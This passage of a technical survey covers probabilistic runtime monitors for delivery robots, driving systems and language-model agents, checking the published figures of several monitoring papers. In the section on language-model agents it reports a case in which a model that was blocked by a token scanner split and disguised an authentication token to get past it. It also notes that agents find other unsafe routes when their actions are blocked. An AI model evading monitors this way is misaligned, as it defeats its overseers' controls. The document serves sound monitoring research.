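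Leaving out the 80 stops gives 4/20 = 0.20, the correct value. This works because, in the robot's model, the next step depends only on the present mode, and the operator's decision depends only on past observations. It fails if the operator can see something the model leaves out, such as a crowd ahead, and stops the robot mainly in dangerous cases, because the remaining steps are then the safer ones. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns of this for patients, since the untreated ones mostly have a low predicted risk. Its simulations also examine how too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has deteriorated.

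A simulator avoids the problem because the engineer can run the same trip with and without the intervention. However, the simulator may leave out the circumstances that cause real violations, which makes the result less reliable. Running the monitor silently before it is put into use gives real outcomes, but exposes people to every violation during that time.

Another remedy is to withhold some interventions at random. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) proposes keeping a random group of cases for which nobody computes the risk, so it can't influence their treatment. These cases give an unbiased estimate but lose any benefit of the predictions. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) looks for the best size for this group, since a small group gives inaccurate estimates and a large one leaves many cases unprotected.

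A monitor's operator can instead ignore a random tenth of the alarms to see how many end in a violation. With 590 alarms in 10,000 runs, the operator would ignore 59, and about 9 or 10 of those would end in a violation. The estimated share of correct alarms would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so it might be anywhere from 7 to 26 per cent. The violations would cost about €950, and the operator would save €649 on stops.

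Withholding stops is acceptable when a violation would lead only to a small fine, but not when it could injure a pedestrian. The operator could limit the practice to places where a violation is harmless, such as a zone closed to the public at night. But the robot's behaviour and sensor readings differ between empty and crowded zones, so the results may not carry over to the alarms that matter most.

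## Monitors for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through *tools*. It writes a request to read a file, run a command or send an email, and a program carries out the request. Many constraints on these agents concern combinations of actions. For example, an office assistant is allowed to read a confidential customer file and send emails, but it must not email the customer's details to an outside address. A monitor that checks each action separately will approve both the reading and the sending. Prohibiting either action would prevent the leak, but the assistant could no longer do its job.

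An agent can also split up a forbidden action so that no part of it looks forbidden. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from internal use of a model that works alone for long periods. The model tried to extract other systems' private solutions to a problem from the evaluation system. A scanner detected an authentication token in the first attempt and blocked it. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them when its program ran, so the complete token never reached the scanner.

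After incidents like this, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work continues. In a replay of a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The post is good evidence that single-action checks can fail. But it is weak evidence for any particular replacement, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how the monitor works, what share of unwanted actions it detects or how often it raises false alarms.

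### A Markov chain learned from an agent's runs

*ProbGuard*, which first appeared in 2025 as Pro2Guard and which its developers revised in 2026, does disclose its method. An engineer prepares the monitor for a task as follows:

1. Choose the predicates that define the states, such as "stove on" and "agent in kitchen".
2. Let the agent attempt the task 30 times, and record the state at each step.
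3. Estimate the transition probabilities from the counts, with additive smoothing (a = 1) for the physically possible transitions. In the stove example, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, agent in kitchen" led to "stove on", a probability of about 17 per cent.
4. Use a model checker to compute, for each state, the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state.

During a run, the monitor evaluates the predicates, looks up the probability of compliance from the current state and responds if it is too low. It can stop the agent or add a written alert to its prompt. The alert names the rule, the current state and the transition that makes a violation likely. For example, if the risk of a violation is 0.14 and the alarm threshold is 0.1, the alert may lead the agent to turn off the stove before it leaves the kitchen. The agent still chooses its next action after an alert.

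This monitor is simpler than the delivery robot's because its predicates are directly observable, so it has no hidden state and needs no filtering. The basic version also has no fixed horizon, because the risk covers the whole remaining run. With the probabilities stored in advance, a check takes less than 50 milliseconds for up to 32 states, far less than a language model takes to choose an action.

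The drawback of this simplicity is that the monitor uses no information outside the predicates. It assigns the same state, and therefore the same risk, to an agent that has just written "I will switch off the stove before I go" and an agent that has forgotten the stove.

### Warnings for a driving system

In half of the evaluation, the researchers applied *ProbGuard* to Apollo, the driving system mentioned earlier, which combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and doesn't involve a language model. They wanted to show that the monitor works regardless of which software chooses the actions. The Apollo results therefore provide little evidence about how predictable a language model is.

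The table gives the average lead time in seconds for seven scenarios that end in a violation. Each column uses a different alarm threshold, expressed as a risk.

| Rule in the scenario | Alarm above 0.7 | Alarm above 0.5 | Alarm above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop for a red light (first scenario) | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| No collision (first scenario) | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
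| Stop for a red light (second scenario) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Stop for a red light (third scenario) | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| No collision (second scenario) | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| *False-alarm rate on safe drives* | *0%* | *75%* | *100%* |

At the only threshold without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The shortest, at 0.01 seconds, was useless because the monitor needs about 0.1 seconds to compute a risk. The longest warning in the table, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that flagged every safe scenario, so lead time alone is a poor measure of a monitor.

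The false-alarm rate of zero is also uncertain. The safe drives covered six scenarios, and the paper doesn't give the number of drives. If there was one drive per scenario, seeing no false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to 39 per cent.

*ProbGuard* compares its monitor with REDriver, an older system that measures how close the car is to breaking a rule, and concludes that its own monitor predicts violations earlier. But REDriver at its most sensitive setting warned earlier than *ProbGuard*'s monitor at its zero-false-alarm setting in three scenarios, later in two and at the same time in two. Without a false-alarm rate for REDriver, these lead times can't show which monitor is better.

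### Fewer unsafe runs, and fewer finished tasks

The other half of the evaluation used a language-model agent, built on GPT-4o mini, that did chores in a simulated household:

| Response | Alarm threshold (risk) | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Alert in the prompt | 0.1 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
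| Stop | 0.3 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.1 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The alert gave the best result here, with fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping at a threshold of 0.5. It still reduced completed tasks by 11.6 percentage points while reducing unsafe runs by 26.6 points, which is worthwhile if an unsafe run does more than 0.44 times as much harm as a completed task does good. Moving from the alert to the strictest stop reduces unsafe runs by another 11.5 points and completed tasks by another 37.3 points, which is worthwhile only if an unsafe run does more than three times as much harm as a completed task does good.

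The rows for stopping also give a rough estimate of how well the monitor tells bad runs from good ones. This estimate is calculated from the paper's figures and assumes that the stopped runs would otherwise have ended in the same proportions as unmonitored ones. At a threshold of 0.3, stopping prevented 87 per cent of the violations and 66 per cent of the completions. Stopping a random 66 per cent of runs would have prevented 66 per cent of both. At 0.7, the figures are 28 and 18 per cent. Joining the points for all four settings gives an AUC of roughly 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the drop to 2.60 per cent unsafe runs therefore came from the monitor stopping nearly every run.

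One likely reason is the small amount of data. The researchers used 30 recorded runs per scenario or task, explaining that they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with realistic amounts of data, not to certify it. Their own bounds require 185 to 1,016 runs of the driving system to estimate the probability of a violation to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. For household tasks, a stronger guarantee that covers every property of the chain at once requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Thirty runs are enough to notice a violation that happens 40 per cent of the time. If a violation happens in one run in 100, there is a 74 per cent chance that it never appears in the data, and the smoothing then determines its estimated probability.

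Each task also needs its own chain, so an operator has no risk estimate for a new task until the agent has attempted it many times.

### Five levels of risk for data leaks

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, designed one set of states for any agent that handles data. The state has three parts:

- the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, from none to credentials (five levels)
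- the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far, from reading to network access (four levels)
- how far its actions can be undone (three levels)

The first two parts can only rise, so the Markov chain keeps a record of the relevant past, as the countdown automaton did for deadlines. Twelve rules then reduce the 60 combinations to five risk levels: Safe, Mild, Elevated, Critical and Violated.

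Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise customer feedback and send it to the team. The agent reads customer records that count as sensitive, which moves it from Safe to Mild. It saves them to a working file and stays in Mild. When it then sends an email, the combination of sensitive data, network access and an irreversible action moves it to Violated, an absorbing state.

Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks and recorded 357 runs. From 285 of these they estimated the following transition probabilities:

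| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

The matrix gives the risk from Mild by the same backward calculation as for the delivery robot. An agent in Elevated or Critical has a 0.07 chance of a violation at each step, so its risk over four steps is 1 − 0.93⁴ = 0.252. The four-step risk from Mild comes to 0.393. Over five steps, the risk from Mild is therefore

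0.74 × 0.393 + 0.13 × 0.252 + 0.13 = 0.454

The paper reports 46.3 per cent, and rounding in the published matrix can explain the difference.

Over the same five steps, the risk from Critical is only about 0.30, so an agent in Mild is in more danger than an agent in Critical. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute this to the mixture of tasks. Mild occurs mostly in tasks where the agent is about to send something, while Critical also occurs in technical tasks that end harmlessly. The single chain leaves out a variable that matters, just as merging the robot's Nominal and Drifting modes did. They therefore fitted a separate chain for each category of task:

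| Category | Runs | Violations | Risk over five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from Mild, 97% from Elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% from every state |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Below 5% from every state |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | Below 5% from every state |

The paper also reports that every agent will eventually violate the constraint if nobody supervises it. This result arises because the chain, like the delivery robot's first model, has no state for finishing the task. But 86 of the 90 administration runs finished without a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori advise reading the result with care and base their monitor on finite horizons.

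They tested the monitor on the remaining 72 runs, of which 38 ended in a violation. One baseline raised an alarm whenever the agent used a network tool or ran code with sensitive data. The other two used a language model to check at each step whether the current action was a violation, but only one of them included the three most recent actions as context.

| Monitor | Violations detected | False-alarm rate |
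|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model, current action only | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model, with three recent actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift's average lead time was 3.7 steps, in runs with an average length of 8.3 steps.

### How much the task category explains

These figures are impressive, but the category table suggests a much simpler monitor that ignores the agent's behaviour and flags every data-handling and communication task and no others. The paper's counts imply that this rule would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8 per cent) and raise false alarms in 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7 per cent).

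The match is even closer on the test set. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the proportions of categories and outcomes the same when they split the data, so the 72 test runs should include about 20 communication runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 with violations. Flagging all 40 would detect 36 of the 38 violations (94.7 per cent) and raise false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8 per cent), which are exactly the reported rates.

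Other combinations of hits and false alarms give the same totals, so this doesn't prove that the monitor was responding only to the category, but other results support that explanation. The paper finds the best balance at thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5. In every state, the risk is above that range for data-handling tasks and far below it for technical tasks, so every data-handling run triggers an alarm and no technical run does. Adding the previous state to the chain improved its predictions of the next state from 75.3 to 81.6 per cent but left the detection and false-alarm rates unchanged, as would happen if the category had already determined which runs the monitor flags.

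None of the baselines used the category, so the comparison may mostly show that the category is informative. The category rule would be a fairer baseline. The chain may still be useful for timing, because it lets a communication task proceed until the agent reaches Mild, whereas the category rule would interrupt every such task at the start. It is unknown whether the chain can separate harmful runs from harmless ones within a category. Only data handling comes close to having enough of both to test this, and its roughly four safe test runs are too few.

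A second problem is that the labels rely on a risk level that depends on which tool the agent used and how sensitive its files were, but not on what it wrote. If the agent reads customer records, removes all the personal details and emails the summary the user asked for, the run can still count as a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks, which was 100 per cent. A task that requires the agent to read sensitive data and then send a message is almost certain to be labelled a violation, however careful the agent is.

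The labels may also have made the baselines look worse. A language model that correctly judged a cleaned-up email to be harmless would be marked as missing a violation. In a small test of a second model, Claude Haiku, violation rates by category over 19 runs were close to those for Claude Sonnet on the same tasks. The researchers see this as a sign that drift comes more from the structure of the task than from the model, but labels that follow from the task would produce the same pattern.

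### Weighing rules with Markov logic

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) evaluates the action an agent has just proposed, without forecasting. It uses a Markov logic network to combine the rules that apply.

Before deployment, a language model extracts rules from policy documents such as the EU AI Act or a company handbook and turns each one into a logical formula. The system groups the rules by the action they govern and learns a weight for each from labelled runs. When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules and uses search tools, content classifiers and the agent's history to decide which statements in them are true. It then compares two possible worlds that differ only in whether the agent acts. The action passes if

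P(agent acts) − P(agent does not act) ≥ ε

where ε is a tolerance that the operator chooses.

Suppose a rule against emailing private data has weight 2, and ε = 0. If an email contains private data, the world that breaks the rule has probability 0.12, as at the crowded crossing, and the other world has probability 0.88. The difference is 0.12 − 0.88 = −0.76, so ShieldAgent blocks the email. If the email contains no private data, neither world breaks the rule, so both have probability 0.5 and ShieldAgent allows the email.

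A second rule that favours sending whatever the user requests can reverse this verdict. If its weight is 3, the difference for the email with private data is +0.46, and the monitor allows the leak. Soft rules reduce false alarms when some extracted rules are wrong, but they also let a strong rule favouring action outweigh a prohibition.

The probabilities in this calculation are not risks, because training penalizes the system only when the difference has the wrong sign, and doesn't require the numbers to match real frequencies. A probability of 0.12 doesn't mean that 12 per cent of such emails are harmless, so an operator can't compare it with the cost ratio from the threshold rule.

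Chen and colleagues built a test set of about 3,000 unsafe web-browsing runs, together with safe ones, by attacking an agent through its memory or through manipulated web pages. Human reviewers checked the labels. The table averages the results over the two kinds of attack:

| Guard | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Broken rules identified | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 7 |
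| GPT-4o, one rule at a time | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 78 |
| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 61 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 32 |

The abstract claims an improvement of 11.3 per cent over earlier methods, which is the *relative* gain over checking one rule at a time, calculated from the table. GuardAgent, an earlier language-model guard, did slightly better than that baseline, and ShieldAgent beat GuardAgent by 8 percentage points. This is still a clear improvement, and ShieldAgent also raised fewer false alarms and took about half the time. The comparison doesn't show how much the Markov logic network contributed, because ShieldAgent's rules, tools and memory also differ from those of the other guards.

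The results were more modest when ShieldAgent supervised a live agent and gave it feedback. On GitLab, a website for managing code, the share of successful tasks that complied with policy rose from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent, so about half still broke a policy. On shopping sites, the share rose from 46.8 to 65.3 per cent. These figures cover only successful tasks, so they don't show how many tasks failed because of ShieldAgent.

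### Following the data through a run

SafetyDrift treats a cleaned-up file like the original. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a monitor that tracks the probability that each file contains sensitive data. As the agent works, the monitor builds a directed graph of how the agent's files depend on one another. Before the agent sends anything, the monitor computes an upper bound on the probability of a leak.

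In one example, an agent redacts file A, combines it with file B and sends the result to an outside company. A classifier assigns file A a 0.9 probability of being sensitive and file B a 0.2 probability. The redaction tool fails 10 per cent of the time. The outgoing file is sensitive if A was sensitive and the redaction failed, or if B was sensitive.

If these events are independent, the first route has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the leak has probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. But the tool might fail precisely on the kind of data that A contains, which could raise the first route's probability to as much as 0.1. If that route also never coincides with B being sensitive, the probability of a leak could reach 0.3. A monitor that blocks at 0.3 would stop the email if it assumed the worst case and allow it if it assumed independence. The gap can be much larger if the agent runs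 the same redaction tool twice, because the tool may miss the same name both times.

Computing the exact worst case takes exponential time, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues developed an approximation that never understates it. On short sequences of shell commands, with a threshold of 0.2, the approximation blocked every run that the exact worst case would block and no others, taking about 0.2 seconds on average. A simulation that assumed independence missed 40 per cent of those runs. Because the tests used random numbers as classifier probabilities and treated the exact worst-case bound as the correct answer, they show that the approximation is accurate, but not how often it would stop a real leak.

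Long runs are a problem for this method. If an agent merges 20 files that each have a 5 per cent chance of being sensitive, the worst-case bound on the chance that the result is sensitive is 100 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if the files are independent. The monitor would block every email that draws on enough files. Someone also has to specify in advance how each tool passes on sensitive data. That is easy for a command that copies a file, but nobody can do it for the scripts that agents often write and run themselves.

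### Forecasting a violation or blocking the last step

ShieldAgent and the graph of file dependencies both respond only when the agent proposes a harmful action, but they evaluate it in light of what came before. For data leaks, this is often early enough, because the leak requires a tool call that can be blocked. A warning three or four steps earlier would also cover emails that the agent would have cleaned up or never sent. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute the keyword monitor's low detection rate to its reacting only when the agent uses the dangerous tool, which they consider often too late. However, a system that checks each call before carrying it out can still prevent the leak at that point.

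The case for forecasting is stronger when the violation isn't an action that a program can block. An agent breaks the stove rule by staying away while time passes, and a collision isn't a command that a car's software can reject.

An early alert may also help when an agent reacts to a block by trying something else, as OpenAI's model did with the scanner. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment with agents that carry out customer transactions. Even with 94 per cent of unsafe actions blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. An early alert gives the agent a chance to change its plan before committing to it, and the household results are weak evidence that this can work. But none of these studies compared an early alert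 with a refusal of the final action on the same tasks.

Forecasts can also be made without a Markov chain. Alamdari and colleagues suggest letting a model continue the run several times and counting the continuations that contain a violation, or asking the model directly how likely one is. Sampling continuations doesn't require assuming the Markov property or choosing predicates. However, estimating a risk of 5 per cent with a standard error of 2 points takes about 120 continuations, each with simulated replies from the tools. Asking the model takes little compute, but the accuracy of its answers is an open question here, since the language-model baselines in the SafetyDrift study only had to judge the present action.

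The evidence for all of these monitors is thin. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine principal claims the lowest grade of certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. *SafetyDrift* describes *ProbGuard* as the most closely related work but does not test it on the SafetyDrift data. A useful next experiment would label a few hundred data-handling runs by what the agent actually sent, then test both chains, a last-step check and the plain category rule on those runs.

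## When the monitored agent keeps learning

The delivery robot's monitor uses fixed tables, but the robot keeps learning. The tables can become wrong if the robot's *policy* (its way of choosing actions) changes, its surroundings change, or the robot starts doing something the model has no state for.

Suppose that at each step in Drifting the robot either takes a shortcut, which ends in a pedestrian zone 80 per cent of the time, or stays on the street, where it can't enter a zone. If it takes the shortcut at a quarter of these steps, the probability of moving from Drifting to Violated is 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, as in the original table. If further learning changes the policy so that the robot takes the shortcut half the time, the probability becomes 0.40. The streets and the sensor haven't changed, so only the rows that depend on the robot's choices are wrong.

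A change in the environment can make the signal probabilities wrong even if the policy stays the same. During a Christmas market, the signal might fire in Nominal with probability 0.30 instead of 0.10. After one signal, the old model gives a three-step risk of 12.5 per cent, but the correct figure is now 6.6 per cent, so the monitor raises needless alarms. If the city extends a zone, the transition table is wrong too.

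Errors are harder to correct when the agent learns behaviour that the model has no state for. Suppose the robot learns to follow delivery vans, some of which have permits for the zones. While it follows one, it enters a zone with probability 0.10 per step, and the signal fires as rarely as in Nominal. The true three-step risk is 27 per cent, but on a trip where the signal does not fire, the monitor's estimate settles at about 4 per cent. Collecting more counts would only mix the van-following behaviour into the rows for existing states.

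### The robot after an update

Take the policy change from the first example. Drifting now leads to Violated with probability 0.40, to itself with 0.50 and to Nominal with 0.10 as before. The monitor still has the old table:

| Three-step risk | Old model | Correct after the update |
|---|---|---|
| From Nominal | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| From Drifting | 44% | 70% |
| After one signal | 12.5% | 20.6% |
| After two signals | 28.4% | 41.4% |

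Suppose the log has 200 visits to Drifting from before the update, 40 of which led to a violation, and 20 visits since, 8 of which did. The observed violation rate has doubled from 0.20 to 0.40, but pooling all the visits gives 48/220, or about 0.22. The pooled estimate would get halfway to the new rate only after 200 visits since the update, with about 80 violations.

Using only the 20 new visits gives an estimate of 0.40, which happens to be correct, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.61. The three-step risk from Drifting could then be between 47 and 84 per cent. Narrowing the interval to about 0.10 either side would take roughly 90 visits and 37 violations. The operator is trying to prevent the same violations that would correct the model, and every successful stop keeps one out of the log.

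The model can avoid part of this difficulty by representing the robot's choices separately. The log records a turn into the shortcut even if the operator then stops the robot. If the robot takes the shortcut on 10 of 20 visits, the estimated probability of a violation is 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40. This estimate requires no new violations, but it assumes that the shortcut is as dangerous as before.

### Forgetting old data

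One compromise between the two estimates is to give older visits less weight. Calinescu, Johnson and Rafiq's *Using Observation Ageing to Improve Markovian Model Learning in QoS Engineering* (2011) describes a Bayesian method for learning Markov chains that weights each observation by its age.

A simple version multiplies all the old counts by a fixed factor at every new visit. The table shows the estimated probability of a violation after 20 visits at the new rate, if the violations are spread evenly, and the random error that the same setting causes as long as the robot does *not* change:

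| Weight lost per visit | Estimate after 20 new visits | Standard error at a constant rate of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| None (200 old visits) | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 2% | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.09 |

Faster forgetting gives a better estimate soon after a change and a worse one the rest of the time. With a loss of 2 per cent per visit, the weights never add up to more than 50 visits, however long the robot runs. That is far too few to estimate the probability of an event that occurs once in 100 visits, so forgetting suits frequent transitions much better than rare violations.

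The 2011 paper reports that ageing was effective in a case study on bioinformatics workflows whose parameters changed over time. A workflow can fail often without hurting anyone, so its operator can observe failures at a rate that nobody would accept for the robot.

Even with forgetting, an estimate always lags behind a steady change. *Predicting Non-functional Requirement Violations in Autonomous Systems* (Fang, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2024) fits straight-line segments to the recent values of a system's parameters and extrapolates them. If the robot's estimated probability is 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 in three successive weeks, the forecast for the fourth week is 0.35. With 40 visits a week, though, the slope's standard error is about as large as the slope itself, so the trend could be noise. Extrapolation also can't predict a sudden jump after a software update.

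### Intervals that respond to conflicting data

The interval monitor of Skurka and colleagues is guaranteed to be cautious as long as the true probabilities lie inside its intervals. After 40 visits, the robot's interval for the probability of a violation from Drifting ran from 0.102 to 0.298. The update moves the true value to 0.40, outside this interval, so the guarantee no longer holds, but the monitor's output does not show this.

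Their rule for updating intervals comes from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022). It was designed partly for data that conflict with what the model has learned, and it gives the old bounds less weight when a conflict occurs. After a long history, this change alone has little effect. With 200 old visits, the robot's interval runs from 0.19 to 0.24, and the 20 new visits move it only to 0.21 to 0.25.

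Suilen and colleagues therefore cap the number of visits for which an old interval can count. With a cap of 20 in a conflict, the same new data move the interval to about 0.30–0.32, and a second such batch moves it to 0.35–0.36. The interval adapts much faster, but its width is misleading because it halves with each batch, although an estimate based on so few visits can easily be off by 0.1. The rule can widen an interval if the new frequencies break only lower bounds or only upper bounds, but here they break both, since violations have become more common and staying in Drifting less common.

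The experiment that tested the cap used a chain of 30 states. One action moves to the next state with probability 0.95 and otherwise returns to the start, a second action has these probabilities reversed, and a third has even odds. After 100 to 100,000 runs, Suilen and colleagues swapped the transition probabilities so that the opposite action became the best one. They found that only the interval method found the best choice of actions both before and after the swap, and that it adapted faster with a lower cap.

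A monitor needs more than this, because a risk figure depends on the actual probabilities, while the learner only has to work out which action is better. The learner also kept trying other actions a fifth of the time, which would be undesirable for a delivery robot near a pedestrian zone. The swap didn't change which transitions were possible, so the test doesn't cover the robot that follows vans. Suilen and colleagues excluded intervals with a sample-bound guarantee from this test, because the guarantee becomes meaningless when the distribution changes.

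### Testing whether the model still fits

Before relearning anything, an engineer may want to know whether the model has become wrong. Filtering already computes the probability that the model gave to each new observation, which is the total it divides by at each step (0.125 for the robot's first signal). If these totals stay lower than the model predicts over many steps, the model probably no longer fits. A total of zero is a clearer sign, because it means the observation was impossible under the model.

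Counting violations gives a more direct test. At the old rate of 0.20, 8 or more violations in 20 visits would occur about 3 per cent of the time, so a count that high would lead a test at the 5 per cent level to reject the old model. At the new rate, which is twice as high, only 58 per cent of batches of 20 visits contain 8 or more violations, so the test would miss the change about four times in ten. If the rate had not changed, the test would still raise a false alarm about once in 31 batches.

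Improbable behaviour can also be harmless. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a cart, then varied gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings the runs became very improbable compared with the training runs, yet the pole and cart stayed within safe limits. The van-following robot is the opposite case, because it behaves dangerously while its signals look ordinary.

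A failed test is therefore good reason to distrust the risk figure, but not to stop the robot. The operator could lower the alarm threshold until the engineer has new data.

### What adaptive runtime verification adapts

Adaptive runtime verification adjusts how closely a monitor watches different objects, but does not adapt the monitor to a changing system. In *Adaptive Runtime Verification* (2012), Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues monitored a file system in the Linux kernel to check that a program held a lock while it used certain data. The monitor observed only some function calls and filled the gaps with a hidden Markov model, as in the Mars rover test. It also estimated how many steps each data object was from a violation, and used special processor registers to continuously watch the object closest to one in each thread.

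The researchers repeatedly ran an error-free version of the file system, to count false alarms, and a version with an error they had inserted. The table gives averages over these runs:

| Share of calls watched | Extra watching | False alarms | Inserted error detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 30.3 | 23.0% |
| 50% | Random object | 11.7 | 57.4% |
| 50% | Most endangered object | 12 | 50.1% |
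| 75% | None | 47 | 31.2% |
| 75% | Random object | 36 | 69.3% |
| 75% | Most endangered object | 17 | 79.4% |
| 85% | None | 5,502 | 34.1% |
| 85% | Random object | 5,606 | 72.3% |
| 85% | Most endangered object | 5,449 | 85.1% |

Most of the gain in detection came from watching more. Choosing which object to watch by its estimated danger added 10 to 13 points at the two higher settings but did worse than a random choice at 50 per cent. Bartocci and colleagues did not know why false alarms increased when the monitor observed more.

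The monitor adjusts its attention as it runs, but its model stays fixed. The researchers learned the model's three states from 1,000 recorded runs and computed all the distances to a violation in advance. If an update changed how the kernel uses its locks, the monitor would allocate its attention using outdated estimates. Watching risky objects more closely would supply data that could be used to relearn the model, but this system does not use the data that way.

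### Error margins that follow recent mistakes

*Adaptive conformal prediction* drops the assumption that calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable. In the version that Lin and colleagues use, a neural network forecasts a vehicle's next five positions from its last five. The monitor computes the smallest forecast distance to an obstacle, minus the required distance, and raises an alarm if the result is below an allowance C. The allowance is a high quantile of the errors observed so far. Five steps later the true distance is known, and the monitor changes the quantile according to

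new δ = δ + γ × (target − miss)

where 1 − δ is the quantile in use, γ is a small step size, and "miss" is 1 if the forecast was too optimistic by more than C and 0 otherwise. With the paper's target of 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers δ by 0.0045, which tends to raise the allowance, and each success raises δ by 0.0005. The two balance when one forecast in ten is a miss.

The error is a distance that the monitor can measure at every step, so the monitor can learn from uneventful driving as well as from violations. This is an advantage over counting transitions into Violated.

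The guarantee holds for any change in the data, but it limits only the long-run average rate of misses. With these settings, the formula in the paper allows up to 21 misses beyond the target of one in ten, so a run of 200 steps may contain 41 misses, and all of them could fall just before collisions.

A large allowance also causes many false alarms, so Lin and colleagues add *incremental learning*. The monitor saves stretches of driving with large forecast errors and groups similar ones. A new forecasting network is then trained for each group. During a run, the monitor uses the network whose training data best match the recent positions. It keeps the old networks so that its forecasts for ordinary conditions don't get worse.

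They tested the method on two simulated vehicles. One was a small car in a corridor 1.5 metres wide, which had to stay 0.3 metres from the walls. Its laser scanner lost 5 of its 21 rays or received added noise. The other was a race car trained with one other vehicle on the track and then tested with up to five. Each cell gives the share of violations predicted, followed by the share of alarms that were correct:

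| Method | Five rays missing | Strongest noise | Up to five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 48% / 100% | 79% / 97% | 82% / 71% |
| Ordinary conformal | 56% / 85% | 90% / 79% | 90% / 67% |
| Adaptive conformal | 56% / 92% | 96% / 61% | 97% / 54% |
| Adaptive, with incremental learning | 94% / 76% | 98% / 79% | 98% / 59% |

With incremental learning, the average lead time was between 4.75 and 4.93 steps, out of a possible 5. The adaptive allowance helped with noise and traffic. When rays were missing, it predicted no more violations than the ordinary method, and almost all of the improvement came from the new networks. In traffic, two alarms in five were still false.

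Training the new networks partly brings back the need for examples of violations. In the missing-ray tests, training weighted errors in crash runs four times as heavily as errors in other runs, and the crashes came from a simulator. The monitor also received exact information about the vehicle's position and every obstacle. In both studies, the sensors or the traffic changed while the vehicle's policy stayed fixed. Lin and colleagues suggest that the method would also work for agents that learn during operation, but they did not test this.

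### Relearning the model at each update

If an agent changes only when its developer releases a new version, an engineer can treat each version as a new system and learn its model in a simulator before release. The updated robot visits Drifting 2.5 times per run on average, so the 738 visits needed for an error of at most 0.05 would take about 300 simulated runs. A language-model agent with a separate Markov chain for each task, as in *ProbGuard*, would need 1,200 runs for every new version if it had 40 tasks and each needed 30 runs.

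The engineer can also keep the old data but give them less weight. In the robot example, treating the 200 old visits as 20 gives an estimate of (4 + 8) ÷ (20 + 20) = 0.30. This method adjusts to the new version faster than pooling all the data at full weight, and its estimates fluctuate less than those from the new data alone. If the model separates the agent's choices from their consequences, the engineer can also keep the old estimates of the consequences and relearn only how often the new version makes each choice.

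None of this suits a robot that learns every day, because its policy will have changed by the time the simulations finish. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues argue in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* that software that changes itself needs to be checked continually while it runs, as well as before release. The runtime checks recompute the risk from the latest model, so they are only as current as that model's estimates.

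### Assuming the worst about the agent's choices

The remaining option is to make no prediction about the policy. Junges and colleagues took the maximum risk over every way a ground vehicle might move, and the same computation can treat the monitored agent's actions as unknown. They let each choice depend on everything that has happened so far in the run, so the maximum also covers an agent that learns during the run.

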